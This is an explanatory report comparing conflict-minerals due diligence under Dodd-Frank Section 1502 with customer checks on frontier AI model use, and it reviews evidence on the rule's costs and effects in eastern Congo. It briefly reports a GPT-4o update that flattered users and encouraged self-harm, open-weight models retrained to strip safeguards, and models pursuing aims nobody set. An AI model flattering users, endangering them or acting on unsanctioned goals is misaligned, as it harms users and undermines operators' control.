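# Conflict minerals due diligence and the tracing of frontier AI model use

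## Why compare mineral supply chains with access to AI models?

Conflict minerals are ores and metals whose trade may pay for armed conflict. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made the term familiar, deals with tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG, or 3T without the gold) and with the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its nine neighbours. It led to a rule that makes companies ask where the metals in their products come from. Such work is called due diligence, which means the steps a company takes to find, reduce and report harm linked to its business relationships.

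A similar question has since come up in artificial intelligence (AI), though about customers rather than suppliers. Companies that build the most capable models sell access to customers they have never met, or publish the models outright, and some users want help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Could an AI company find out who uses its models and for what, much as a phone maker tries to find out whose mines its minerals come from? Mineral rules are old enough for researchers to have measured their effects, including unintended harm. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how closely the two kinds of chain resemble each other.

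### Armed groups, mines and due diligence

Artisanal mining uses many workers and little machinery to extract valuable ore that is easy to reach. The OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals* attributes 25 per cent of world tantalum production to it. An armed group can make money from such a mine without running it, by holding the pit, the road or the border post and charging everyone who passes. Chhai Bunsonareach describes one such post in allAfrica's *Violence, Profit, and the Economy Sustaining Eastern Congo's Endless War* (2026), where soldiers of the Congolese army let bicycles loaded with ore through one at a time, at fifty cents each. At least four thousand pass every day, which brings in two thousand dollars.

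Rebels do the same on a larger scale. M23, a group that Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo by April 2024. Rubaya produces coltan, the ore of tantalum, and meets around 15 per cent of the world's demand for the metal, which is used in the capacitors of phones, laptops and cars. The campaign group Global Witness (2026) reports in *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* that traders pay M23 four dollars on every kilogram and the Rwandan government another three, then show M23's receipt at roadblocks and at the border. The United Nations estimates that M23 earns $800,000 a month from taxing coltan. M23's receipt is probably a more accurate record of the coltan's origin than any other certificate in the trade, but buyers further along the supply chain presumably never see it.

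Minerals did not start this war. According to Global Witness, M23 showed little interest in them at first, and allAfrica's *How Rwanda-Backed M23 Rebels Finance Their War in DR Congo* (2026) reports that the group pays its fighters and its parallel administration from taxes as well as minerals. M23 still uses violence to control the mines. ABC News' *Amnesty accuses M23 of abuses amounting to war crimes at Congo mines* (2026) covers Amnesty International's allegation that M23 unlawfully killed miners while trafficking ore to Rwanda.

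A phone company that wants to avoid conflict minerals cannot inspect every mine, so it follows a procedure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted guidance for minerals in 2011. Under the OECD's general six-step framework, a company writes the aim of avoiding harm into its policies, looks for actual and possible harm, stops or reduces that harm, tracks whether the measures worked, reports on them, and helps to repair damage where appropriate. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) lays out the same six steps for firms that develop or use AI. The OECD standards are voluntary, but some governments have written parts of them into law.

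Organizations disagree about how far companies should withdraw from risky places. Global Witness tells buyers to stop taking coltan from Rwanda unless they have themselves checked its origin and grade before export. The OECD wants companies to drop suppliers with a reasonable risk of links to conflict, but it warns against leaving whole regions. At least 45 million people worldwide depend on artisanal mining, and most of them have no connection to any militia.

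### Models, weights and APIs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, or a cloud company's, and let customers send requests through an interface called an API. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

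*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model whose weights it had not released. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. An open release, by contrast, has "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. The second example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had over three million downloads a month, and existing copies would still run if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

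People who hold weights can also retrain them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. They also cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. A capability available only through an API today may therefore be downloadable within about a year, and anyone designing checks on API customers has to account for that.

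The checks proposed for AI come mostly from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it, and whether its activity fits its stated purpose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed such a scheme for cloud companies that rent out the computing power for training large models. That would reveal who builds a model, but the AI company would have to check who uses it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says this might include asking customers for identification and what they want the model for, drawing up a risk profile, monitoring requests and answers for suspicious patterns, and reporting those to the police. It also notes that checks take money and time, keep out some legitimate users, and attach a verified name to conversations that can be as private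 as a therapy session.

### Two chains

Mineral buyers and AI developers both have to answer for people several steps away whom they cannot see, and the firms in between have reasons not to help identify them. Traders buy ore from many places and blend it to suit their clients. According to the OECD, some suppliers withhold the ore's origin because buyers might otherwise go straight to the source. Global Witness found that Rwandan exporters and the foreign traders who buy from them often share owners or directors, and it suspects that the extra link exists to obscure the chain. Several of the traders and smelters it names deny handling conflict ore. A reseller of AI access has a similar reason to withhold its customer list, since the developer could use it to sell to those customers directly.

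The table follows each chain from its source to its user.

| Mine to phone | What people there know | Model to end user | What people there know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | Miners, and whoever taxes them, know the origin and the payment | Developer (the firm that has to check) | Holds the weights; through its own API, receives every request and knows the account |
| Local trader or smuggler | Knows the pit, the route and the tolls | Cloud company that hosts the model | Knows the billing account and carries the traffic |
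| Exporter | Knows its sellers; may mix their ore before it adds tags and papers | Reseller or app maker | Knows its own customers, who may reach the developer as a single account |
| International trader | Knows the exporter and the papers; blends again | End user | Knows the purpose, and what becomes of the answer |
| Smelter | Last firm to handle the ore; mixes origins for good | Anyone who downloads open weights | Knows its own use, which nobody else can see |
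| Component maker and phone brand (the firms that have to check) | Often know the smelters' names, seldom the mines | Anyone who runs a copy that others have modified | Knows its own use; may know little of the copy's history |

The origin of ore from Rubaya becomes hard to trace early in the supply chain. Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* reports that United Nations experts found traders in Rwanda mixing looted ore with local production and passing all of it on as Rwandan. Numbered tags on the bags are supposed to prevent this, but ITSCI, which runs one of the tagging schemes, says it covered only around half of Rwanda's official 3T exports in 2025.

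Both chains also have a chokepoint, a stage where most of the trade passes through a few firms. Global Witness counts seven companies that exported almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and eight smelters that processed most of it. A phone brand is far downstream of the smelters and depends on what they tell it. A frontier developer with an API is itself the chokepoint, because every request passes through one of a handful of such firms. Models with open weights have no chokepoint once the first copies have been released.

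### Where the comparison strains

Mineral rules make a buyer look upstream, towards the source of a product, while AI checks make a provider look downstream, towards its users. The buyer needs to know about past events, such as which pit the ore came from and whether anyone taxed it. These are hard to establish, but they may have left physical evidence. German researchers developed an "analytical fingerprint" that identifies the origin of 3T ore from its geochemistry, although Rwanda questions its reliability and has refused to apply it. An AI provider needs to know what a customer will do with an answer. BlueDot Impact contrasts an unknown entity in North Korea, a state with a record of cyberattacks, with a security firm that looks for holes in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them. The two might send the same request, and no physical test can reveal their intentions, so the provider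 has to judge by who is asking, what they say they want, and what they have asked for before.

An API provider receives the requests themselves and can close an account at once, whereas a phone maker asks its supplier to ask its own supplier, and so on up the supply chain. Apple told its suppliers that their smelters and refiners must suspend purchases of 3T minerals and gold from the DRC and Rwanda. Global Witness asked how Apple could be sure of avoiding such ore when smelters usually mix minerals from different places, but Apple did not answer that question. The API provider can't see everything either. A reseller's account may serve thousands of people, and a user who splits a task across several providers shows each of them only a fragment.

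Ore is bulky, so large-scale smuggling shows up in trade statistics. United Nations experts estimated that smugglers moved more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from the Rubaya area to Rwanda between May and October 2024. Rwanda's coltan exports grew more than 2.5 times between 2021 and 2025, and in 2024 other countries appear to have imported more Rwandan coltan than Rwanda recorded as exports. Inspectors can also detect a false declaration of origin when the amount attributed to a mine exceeds what it could produce. They can't detect copies of a model's weights this way, because copying costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Industry also uses ore up, so smugglers have to bring more every month and a late or clumsy control can still catch later shipments, whereas a control on weights has to work before the first copy gets out.

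The harms also differ. The mineral trade does harm by funding armed groups, and their revenue grows with the amount of ore sold. If checks prevented half of Rubaya's ore from being sold anywhere, M23 would lose roughly half of its levy. With AI, the harm comes from what a user does. A check that misses some users still helps against scams, where volume matters. It may not help against a biological weapon, because one user who gets through could do the damage however many others the provider turned away. However, an API provider can refuse a request before any harm has happened, whereas M23 already has its money when coltan reaches a smelter, so a refusal there can only discourage the next shipment.

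### Which harms a customer check can reach

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour market upheaval. Customer checks bear on malicious use because they could help a provider spot a customer who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and refuse people whom the law or its own terms exclude.

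A list of names is not enough to keep excluded people out, because they can return under new ones. Global Witness found that after ITSCI suspended a Rwandan coltan exporter in April 2025, a new company with the same address in its corporate documents began shipping to three of the exporter's customers. Neither company answered Global Witness's questions. A banned AI customer can similarly open a new account, usually more easily, which is why KYC checks include identifying the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls a company.

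Tracing the use of a model can address some unauthorised copying. In a practice called distillation, a rival sends a model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The rival has to become a customer to do this, so the provider can examine its account and pattern of requests. Stealing the weights from a server is a computer security problem instead, because the hacker never becomes a customer.

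Customer checks do not prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. A model can give false medical advice, or pursue an aim its operators never set, even when the customer is a hospital that has passed every check. Customer records might then help the developer warn the people affected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats loss of control over AI systems as a separate problem from the misuse of open weights, with its own remedies: tests for capabilities that could undermine human control, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and proof that AI systems supervising other AI systems can be trusted. Some of the risk of losing control arises inside the developers, which now use AI to automate much of their own safety work and oversight. The users in that case are the company's own staff or its other models, so there is no outside customer to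 check.

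## What did the US conflict minerals rule require, and how was tracing meant to work?

In 2008 Senators Sam Brownback and Richard Durbin proposed a ban on importing certain products if they contained tin or tantalum ore that abusive groups had mined in the DRC. The bill never became law, and in 2010 Congress chose a disclosure requirement instead of a ban. Section 1502 directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to write a rule making companies report where their 3TG came from. The SEC adopted the rule in August 2012. *Conflict Minerals* (2012) gives this history and the SEC's reasons for the rule. Companies filed their first reports in 2014.

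The rule does not ban or penalize buying conflict minerals. A phone maker could use coltan that M23 had taxed, report the fact accurately and comply in full. It risks SEC enforcement only if it fails to file or files a misleading report. A company that paid M23 directly might violate separate sanctions laws.

### What a company has to do

A company first works out whether the rule applies to it. The rule covers companies that file reports with the SEC, as those with publicly traded shares do, and make products that need 3TG to work or to be made. The metal must have been added intentionally and be present in the finished product. Any amount of tin in a phone's solder counts, but a tungsten drill bit used in the phone factory does not. The rule also covers a company that hires another firm to make its phones and influences what goes into them, but not one that only puts its logo on a generic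 phone. Mining companies are exempt unless they also manufacture.

The company must then make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", asking in good faith whether its metals came from the DRC or its neighbours, or from scrap. The SEC did not prescribe a method, and in practice companies ask their suppliers, who ask theirs. According to IAS Plus' *SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals*, a company may rely on statements from smelters or direct suppliers if it has reason to believe them, and it need not hear from every supplier. It has such a reason if, for example, a recognised industry group has designated the smelter "conflict-free" after an independent audit. A smelter that buys from many countries, including the DRC or its neighbours, is a warning sign.

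If the inquiry gives a company no reason to suspect that its metals came from the covered countries, the company briefly describes the inquiry on Form SD, files the form by the end of May and has nothing more to do that year. The SEC's 2010 draft was stricter and would have required a company to investigate further if it could not rule those countries out. Under the final rule, a company must investigate further only if it knows or has reason to believe that its metals may come from there. A company may therefore have less to do if it learns little, and the main safeguard against this is the requirement that it conduct the inquiry in good faith.

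A company that has to go further must carry out due diligence on the source of its metals and their chain of custody, the record of who held them between the mine and the buyer. The due diligence must follow a recognised framework, and in 2012 the OECD's was the only one the SEC could find. The company then attaches a conflict minerals report to Form SD and posts the report on its website. The report names the smelters and countries of origin, if known, and describes the company's efforts to find the mine.

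Congress also wanted the report to list every product that was not "DRC conflict free". A product qualifies if none of its 3TG financed or benefited armed groups in the covered countries, so tin from a Congolese mine is acceptable if no militia taxes the mine. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the rule let a firm call its products "DRC conflict undeterminable" if it could not tell whether they qualified.

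The law provides for an independent audit of the report, but the auditor has to check only whether the company designed its due diligence along the lines of the framework and whether it did what it described. The auditor does not have to find out where the metal came from, so a company could pass without knowing which mines had supplied it. Since 2014, SEC staff have expected an audit only from companies that choose to call their products "DRC conflict free".

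### Why the checks meet at the smelter

The OECD's guidance for minerals has five steps. A company sets up a policy and a system for tracing its suppliers, looks for risks in its supply chain, and acts on them by pressing a supplier to improve or dropping it. It relies on independent audits at set points in the chain, mainly the smelters, and reports on its work every year.

Smelters matter because they destroy the physical evidence of origin, including the ore's geochemical fingerprint. A tantalum smelter dissolves the ore in acid, separates out the tantalum and turns it into a nearly pure powder. Powder made from Rubaya's coltan is no different from powder made from Australian ore, and no test on a finished phone will reveal which it contains. Gold loses this evidence sooner. According to studies reviewed in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's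 auditor, gold is easier to melt and to separate from the surrounding rock than the 3T.

There are also far fewer smelters than mines. A Congolese official told the GAO that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 3TG mines. After smelting, thousands of factories put the metals into components. An auditor at a smelter can still compare the ore with the papers that came with it, and one visit covers metal that will end up in many companies' products.

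The OECD therefore divides the work at the smelter. Firms upstream trace ore back to the mine, while firms downstream identify their smelters and check that the smelters have done their own due diligence. Industry built separate tools for each half. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), which grew out of an electronics industry association, provides a reporting template for downstream firms and audits the smelters. ITSCI, a scheme run by the tin and tantalum trade bodies, tags sacks of ore upstream.

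### One capacitor, from phone to pit

To find out where the tantalum in one capacitor came from, a phone maker sends the capacitor maker the RMI's Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a standard spreadsheet for listing every smelter. The capacitor maker gets the names from its tantalum powder suppliers and sends the spreadsheet back. The list usually covers all of the capacitor maker's products, so the phone maker learns only which smelters may have supplied this capacitor, and has to trust that the list is complete.

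The phone maker can then look up each smelter on the RMI's public list of those that have passed an audit. For the audit, an auditor visits the plant, compares the ore the smelter bought with the metal it sold and the stock it has left, and examines the purchase papers for a sample of shipments. This is probably the best evidence in the chain, but the phone maker sees the result rather than the papers. Between audits, it trusts the smelter to keep buying in the same way, though smelters can receive warnings during that time. The GAO reports that in May 2024 an industry association alerted the smelters in its assurance programme to armed groups' interference with ore from the DRC and Rwanda.

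The smelter was not at the mine either. It has the exporter's shipping documents, a list of tag numbers and an export certificate under a scheme of the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, a body of twelve African governments. Behind the certificate is a colour for each mine:

| Colour | What it means | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Green | An inspection found that the mine meets all standards, including no conflict and no child labour; it needs a new inspection every year | Allowed |
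| Blue | The exporter's own published risk assessment found the same; the status lasts three years | Allowed |
| Yellow | The mine has broken one or more important criteria and has six months to put this right | Allowed |
| Red | The mine has committed grave breaches | Forbidden for at least six months, and until an inspection clears it |

Many mines are remote and dangerous to reach. A Congolese official told the GAO that inspectors had visited only about two-thirds of the country's artisanal sites between 2017 and 2021. A smelter that relies on a mine's colour may be relying on an old inspection or on the exporter's account of its own supplier.

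ITSCI uses numbered tags to trace ore back to the mine. A government agent at the mine seals each sack with a tag and records the mine, the weight and the date in a logbook. When a trader cleans the ore and repacks it, an agent adds a second tag and records which sacks went into the new one. Anyone with the logbooks can check whether the weights add up from mine to export. Tagging schemes also collect reports of problems along the route. One organisation that works in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi reported 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 of them as serious enough to need immediate attention. In one case, a government agency told the organisation that a militia had fired shots around a mine, burnt down a mining police officer's house and kidnapped his wife and children.

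However, a tag identifies only the sack, so tracing the ore inside depends on the honesty of the agent who closed the sack, who may be underpaid or frightened. Smugglers have since passed off untagged ore with genuine paperwork. The phone maker receives only a smelter's name and an audit result, without the logbooks, colours or certificates.

### How disclosure was supposed to reduce violence

The SEC understood Congress's main purpose to be cutting armed groups' income from minerals, and so putting pressure on them to end the conflict. Getting there from a form that a company files in Washington takes five links:

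1. Disclosure: companies find out whether their metals financed armed groups, and publish what they find.
2. Reputation: customers, investors and campaigners read the reports and reward or punish companies accordingly.
3. Sourcing: companies get their smelters to stop buying ore that pays armed groups, and preferably to buy from clean mines in the same region.
4. Revenue: armed groups lose money, because they cannot sell the ore to somebody else or make up the loss in another way.
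5. Violence: groups with less money fight less, or agree to stop.

Any of these could be true without the next one being true. For example, better reports might not change what a smelter buys, and a militia that loses its coltan income might rob villagers instead of disbanding.

Sourcing was the most disputed link when the SEC consulted on its draft. Congolese mining cooperatives and the governments of Tanzania and Burundi were among those who warned of a de facto boycott, in which buyers leave a region even though no law forbids buying there. The Enough Project, a campaign group that supported the law, replied that Congo's reserves were "too great for world markets to ignore". Senator Durbin and Representative Jim McDermott doubted that a boycott would happen and added that only about one per cent of the Congolese workforce depended on mining. That national figure is a poor guide to the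 east, where the GAO found hardly any legitimate work outside the mines.

The rule also made it cheaper for companies to stop buying from the covered countries than to continue. A company that buys nothing from those countries can stop after the origin inquiry, whereas one that buys from a conflict-free Congolese mine has to carry out due diligence and publish a report. Companies that wanted to keep buying there and improve conditions had limited means to do so. Company representatives told the GAO that only the largest firms have the purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate, and that removing a bad supplier several tiers up the supply chain is slow.

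The revenue link depends on buyers whom the rule does not reach. The rule applies only to companies that report to the SEC, while most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia. Armed groups also have other sources of income. Congress seems to have known that the later links needed watching, because it wrote tests of revenue and violence into the law. The disclosure requirement ends once the President certifies that no armed group is still directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it, and the GAO must report regularly on whether the rule is promoting peace and security.

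### Courts, enforcement and attempts at repeal

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of it, but held that making companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their First Amendment right to free speech by forcing them to condemn their own goods. The declaration was the only part of the scheme that shoppers could have understood easily. Without it, the rule can affect a company's reputation only through people willing to read SEC filings.

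SEC staff weakened the rule further in April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, by announcing that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported only on its origin inquiry and left out due diligence. Staff confirmed to the GAO that the statement does not bind the commissioners, who could still take action. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* told companies that they still had to make the inquiry and file Form SD, and that there had been no notable regulatory update since 2017. The due diligence requirement is thus still law, but a company that ignores it has little reason to expect SEC enforcement.

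Some of the rule's opponents want to abolish it. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda cited it in a speech criticising the SEC's climate disclosure rules, saying that "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*. In January 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill to repeal Section 1502. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, backed the bill in *Support for HFSC Markup* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026). It went onto the House calendar on 19 March, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action after that.

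Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, then wrote to President Trump on 2 June 2026, asking him to consider whether the recent peace accords between the DRC and Rwanda were grounds for ending the requirement, or at least to revise or waive it (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They argued that the rule had cost a great deal without making anyone in Central Africa safer, and that it had driven American firms out of the region and left its minerals to China.

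Ending the requirement would be hard to justify under the law's test while M23 still taxes coltan. A waiver would be easier because the President need only find that it serves national security, but it would expire within two years. The rule remained in force in early December 2026, with no public sign of a waiver, a repeal or a new SEC proposal.

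## Did companies find out where their minerals came from, and what did it cost?

Most companies that investigate still cannot say whether their metals came from the DRC or its neighbours. They have learned much more about the smelters in their supply chains. Setting up the checks probably cost each company around half a million dollars.

### What companies reported

For its last review of the rule, the GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. It recorded what companies concluded after the origin inquiry and, for those that went on to due diligence, what they concluded after that. Percentages from the sample could be off by up to ten percentage points.

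| Where the metals came from | After the origin inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from the covered countries | 47% | 33% |
| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| All from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| Company could not tell | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

The first three rows of the middle column add up to 63 per cent, the share of companies that made what the GAO calls a preliminary determination, up from 49 per cent in 2015. Three-quarters of these companies had found only that their metals *may* have come from the covered countries, and the increase since 2015 came mainly from this group. A phone maker can reach that finding as soon as it learns that one smelter on its list buys from Rwanda. Due diligence should then establish whether the tantalum in its phones really came from there, but most companies cannot determine this.

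The GAO's 2023 report put the preliminary figure for 2022 at 51 per cent, and found that 53 per cent of the companies that did due diligence could not determine where their minerals came from. The samples are too small to tell whether tracing became harder between 2022 and 2023. The series has no later figure because Congress had not asked the GAO for reports after 2024.

The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose by 12 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the fall to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes of business. People in the industry told the GAO that some companies may have stopped filing because they no longer expect the SEC to punish them. If so, the companies still filing are probably the more careful ones, and the percentages above make the rule look more effective than it is.

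About 94 per cent of the companies that still file carried out due diligence in 2023, even though SEC staff had said in 2017 that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left it out. One industry source attributed this to market pressure and fear of losing business.

### Why tracing fails

Nearly all companies start by surveying their suppliers, who may number about a thousand across many tiers. Some electronic components go back and forth between two or three factories. Some distributors refuse to fill in the survey because they don't manufacture anything. Of the companies that ran a survey for their 2023 filing, 42 per cent reported that some suppliers had not replied. About as many filers reported incomplete or wrong answers.

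Even a company with a complete list of its smelters would not know which countries its minerals came from, because smelters treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret. The GAO heard that some audit programmes give buyers only a risk category for each smelter, while others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A phone maker may therefore know that its smelter passed the audit and that some audited smelters buy from Rwanda, but not whether its own does.

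Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, compared all the reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year, with data on each company's complexity, public profile and leverage over suppliers to find what distinguishes companies that can vouch for their supply chains. Companies that operated in many countries, or had large and dispersed supply chains, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. The title of their 2017 article for a business audience gives the overall result: *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*. This is a problem for a rule that relies on big buyers to pressure smelters, since the companies with the most purchasing power often have the most complicated supply chains.

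In the early years, many companies did not find out where their minerals came from partly because supply chains were complex, but also because they had not tried very hard. *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found that only about 7 per cent of companies reported strong due diligence measures in their first filings.

### What companies learned about smelters

The rule's clearest gain is public knowledge of who processes the metals. Before the rule, the OECD and US authorities had publicly identified only about 180 smelters and refiners. In the first years of reporting, companies named 1,041 for tin, tantalum and tungsten alone, 812 of them outside the United States and the European Union. These figures come from *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025), a note for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

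The number of actual plants is probably lower. The count comes from *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026), which extracted 2,349 names from the filings, including 1,041 that at least ten companies listed. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) kept only names that matched the RMI's database and was left with 301 smelters for all four metals. Some of the remaining names may belong to traders, or may be different suppliers' names for the same plant. The sixfold increase suggested by the first two counts is therefore probably too high.

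Only 17 per cent of filers listed their smelters in 2014, and 46 per cent did in 2018. The lists average 170 smelters, so they are more useful to a campaigner who wants to know which smelters exist than to a shopper who wants to know which one made the tantalum in a particular phone.

### Did buyers change smelters?

Baik and colleagues also examined whether companies moved towards smelters that had passed the RMI's audit. Among companies that published the numbers, the certified share of their smelters rose from 44.6 per cent in 2014 to 81.9 per cent in 2018. Much of the rise probably came from smelters they already used becoming certified, rather than from companies switching smelters, since the number of certified smelters in the data grew from 64 to 174 over the same period. The mix of companies also changed, as their number grew from 147 to 316.

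Certification seems to attract buyers. When the researchers followed individual smelters over time, about 23 more companies named a smelter once it was certified. The gain is modest, since by 2018 the average certified smelter appeared on 436 companies' lists and the average uncertified one on 335. A listing is also weak evidence of sales, because suppliers often report every smelter they use for any customer. Still, the hope of more customers gives a smelter a commercial reason to let an auditor in, which the law itself does not provide.

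Public attention also made a small difference. The researchers counted how often people, not automated programs, downloaded each company's filing from the SEC's website. For every 100 downloads, the certified share of a company's smelters was 1.2 percentage points higher two years later, and the company was 4.5 per cent more likely to report that it dropped risky smelters when attempts to improve them failed. A typical company's filings were downloaded 84 times a year, which would explain only about one point of the 37-point rise in the certified share. So readers of SEC filings can't have caused most of the change, unless a few of them were campaigners or large customers who passed on what they had read. Pressure from business customers, who write sourcing conditions into their contracts, seems a more likely cause.

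### What it cost

The SEC expected each company to spend $429,000 to $657,000 at first and $34,000 to $101,000 a year after that. It expected all companies together to spend $3 to $4 billion. These forecasts are consistent only if at least six thousand companies had to comply, and far fewer ever filed. For the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, the SEC's per-company figures give a total initial cost of $570 million to $870 million.

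Opponents of the rule cite a figure in the same range as the SEC's figure for the initial cost. The letter that the House Financial Services Committee published in June 2026 puts the cost at $709 million and six million staff hours, and calls the burden "extraordinary". Those numbers come from an August 2015 Wall Street Journal article, so they cover only the expensive early period. Divided among the companies that filed in 2014, they come to about $537,000 each and 4,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

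The burden of spending $537,000 depends on the company's size. Moreau-Kastler puts the combined annual sales of the companies under the rule at over $9 trillion, an average of more than $5 billion each. For a company of that size, $537,000 is about 0.01% of annual sales. A small manufacturer has to send out the same questionnaires and may have nobody to follow up on the replies.

Later costs are harder to establish. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin put them at €30,000 to €70,000 a year, close to the SEC's forecast. The figures come from the working paper, which gives them in dollars and compares companies under the rule with other listed companies in the same industries. After the law passed, total administrative costs rose by 2.8 per cent more in companies that had to file a full conflict minerals report. Moreau-Kastler multiplies this percentage by average administrative costs of $1,075,716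 per company to get $30,120 a year.

That calculation is probably wrong by a factor of a thousand. A company with sales of several billion dollars cannot pay for its head office, sales staff and accountants with $1 million. If the average is in thousands of dollars, as seems likely, the same 2.8 per cent comes to $30 million a year. No company spends that much on questionnaires about minerals, so the comparison must have picked up other differences between the two groups. Sales fell at least as much in companies that could stop after the origin inquiry as in those that had to file a full report, which is further evidence of such differences. If so, the agreement with the SEC's forecast is a coincidence, and the best figure for later costs remains a prediction from 2012.

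The working paper is more useful on which companies bear the cost. Administrative costs rose most in companies that named many smelters and in industries closer to the mines. Companies that only had to do the origin inquiry showed no clear increase. This fits the incentive the rule gives companies to avoid minerals from the region.

### Do shared audits let buyers off too easily?

Few companies inspect smelters themselves. About 79 per cent of those that filed in 2023 used results from an audit programme such as the RMI's. Some legal scholars object that industry has in effect taken over regulating its own supply chains. They also argue that its audits and checklists let companies appear to take responsibility for suppliers while keeping them at a distance.

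The objection is strongest against checklists that companies fill in about themselves. The RMI offers one, originally developed by Apple, in which a company rates its own handling of 32 social and environmental issues. A company can give itself the top mark on human rights for publicly committing to the United Nations' human rights principles, and nobody outside checks the evidence. But in 2017, 62 per cent of users reported that they fell short on human rights, which suggests that not all of them were using the checklist just to look good.

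Smelter audits are harder to dismiss because outsiders carry them out, but the results have been suspiciously reassuring. Of the companies that did due diligence for 2023, 15 per cent told the SEC they could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups. According to the GAO, all of them concluded that the minerals had not. That year, armed groups were interfering widely with 3T mining in part of North Kivu, the province that includes Rubaya. Perhaps none of that ore reached these companies, or perhaps companies that find their minerals did finance armed groups prefer to report that they could not tell.

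The main argument for sharing audits is that small buyers could not afford their own. An RMI audit costs about $5,800 on average. A company with 170 smelters on its list would pay nearly $1 million to audit each one once, more than the SEC expected it to spend on the whole first year of compliance. Separate audits would also overwhelm the smelters, since a typical certified smelter would receive more than 400 auditors a year. With a shared audit, a hearing aid maker that buys far too little tantalum to insist on a visit gets the same information about a smelter as Apple does.

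The critics want independent checks on what companies report about themselves, government rules for the auditors, and a say for people from mining areas in setting the standards. They do not ask every buyer to repeat the work, which would make little sense. Section 1502 already provides for an independent audit, but only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted one.

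## Did the rule reduce violence in eastern Congo?

The rule probably did not reduce violence in eastern Congo. Most studies find that violence there grew after Congress passed Section 1502, mainly around gold mines, possibly because armed groups moved to those mines when tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3T minerals) brought in less money. The best evidence for the rule comes from areas with many 3T mines, where one team found that conflict eased after companies began filing reports in 2014.

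Battles and attacks on civilians in eastern Congo stayed roughly level from 2004 to 2016, rose steadily from 2017 to 2021 and dipped in 2022, according to figures in the GAO's 2024 report. These totals can't show whether the rule reduced violence, because violence might have been higher or lower without it. Researchers therefore compare places that the rule affected strongly with places that it affected less, and their results depend heavily on which places and dates they choose.

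### How less money can mean more violence

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, argue that armed groups with less money can do more harm, contrary to what Congress expected. They use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". A roaming bandit takes everything he can carry, but one who stays in the same place earns more by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to go on working. He also has a reason to keep other bandits out.

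Many armed groups at Congolese mines behaved like this before the law. Parker and Vadheim give examples in a 2014 draft of their paper, from surveys of mines between 2008 and 2010. At one site, twelve soldiers charged everyone who entered 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs. At another, armed men collected 500 francs from each miner on Thursdays and Fridays. They also extorted minerals and physically harassed miners, so the protection they offered was like a mafia's. Armed groups, including the Congolese army, controlled or regularly visited about half of the mines in the surveys.

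In this theory, a militia can stay at a mine and tax it, rob civilians, or attack another group's mine. After 2010 many Western buyers stopped buying 3T ore from the region, so a tin mine became much less valuable to the militia taxing it. Gold kept its value because smugglers can hide it easily. A militia at a tin mine therefore had less reason to protect the miners and more reason to rob them or fight for a gold mine. The theory predicts looting near 3T mines first, then battles in gold areas. Some groups that already held gold mines might also turn to looting to avoid fighting the newcomers.

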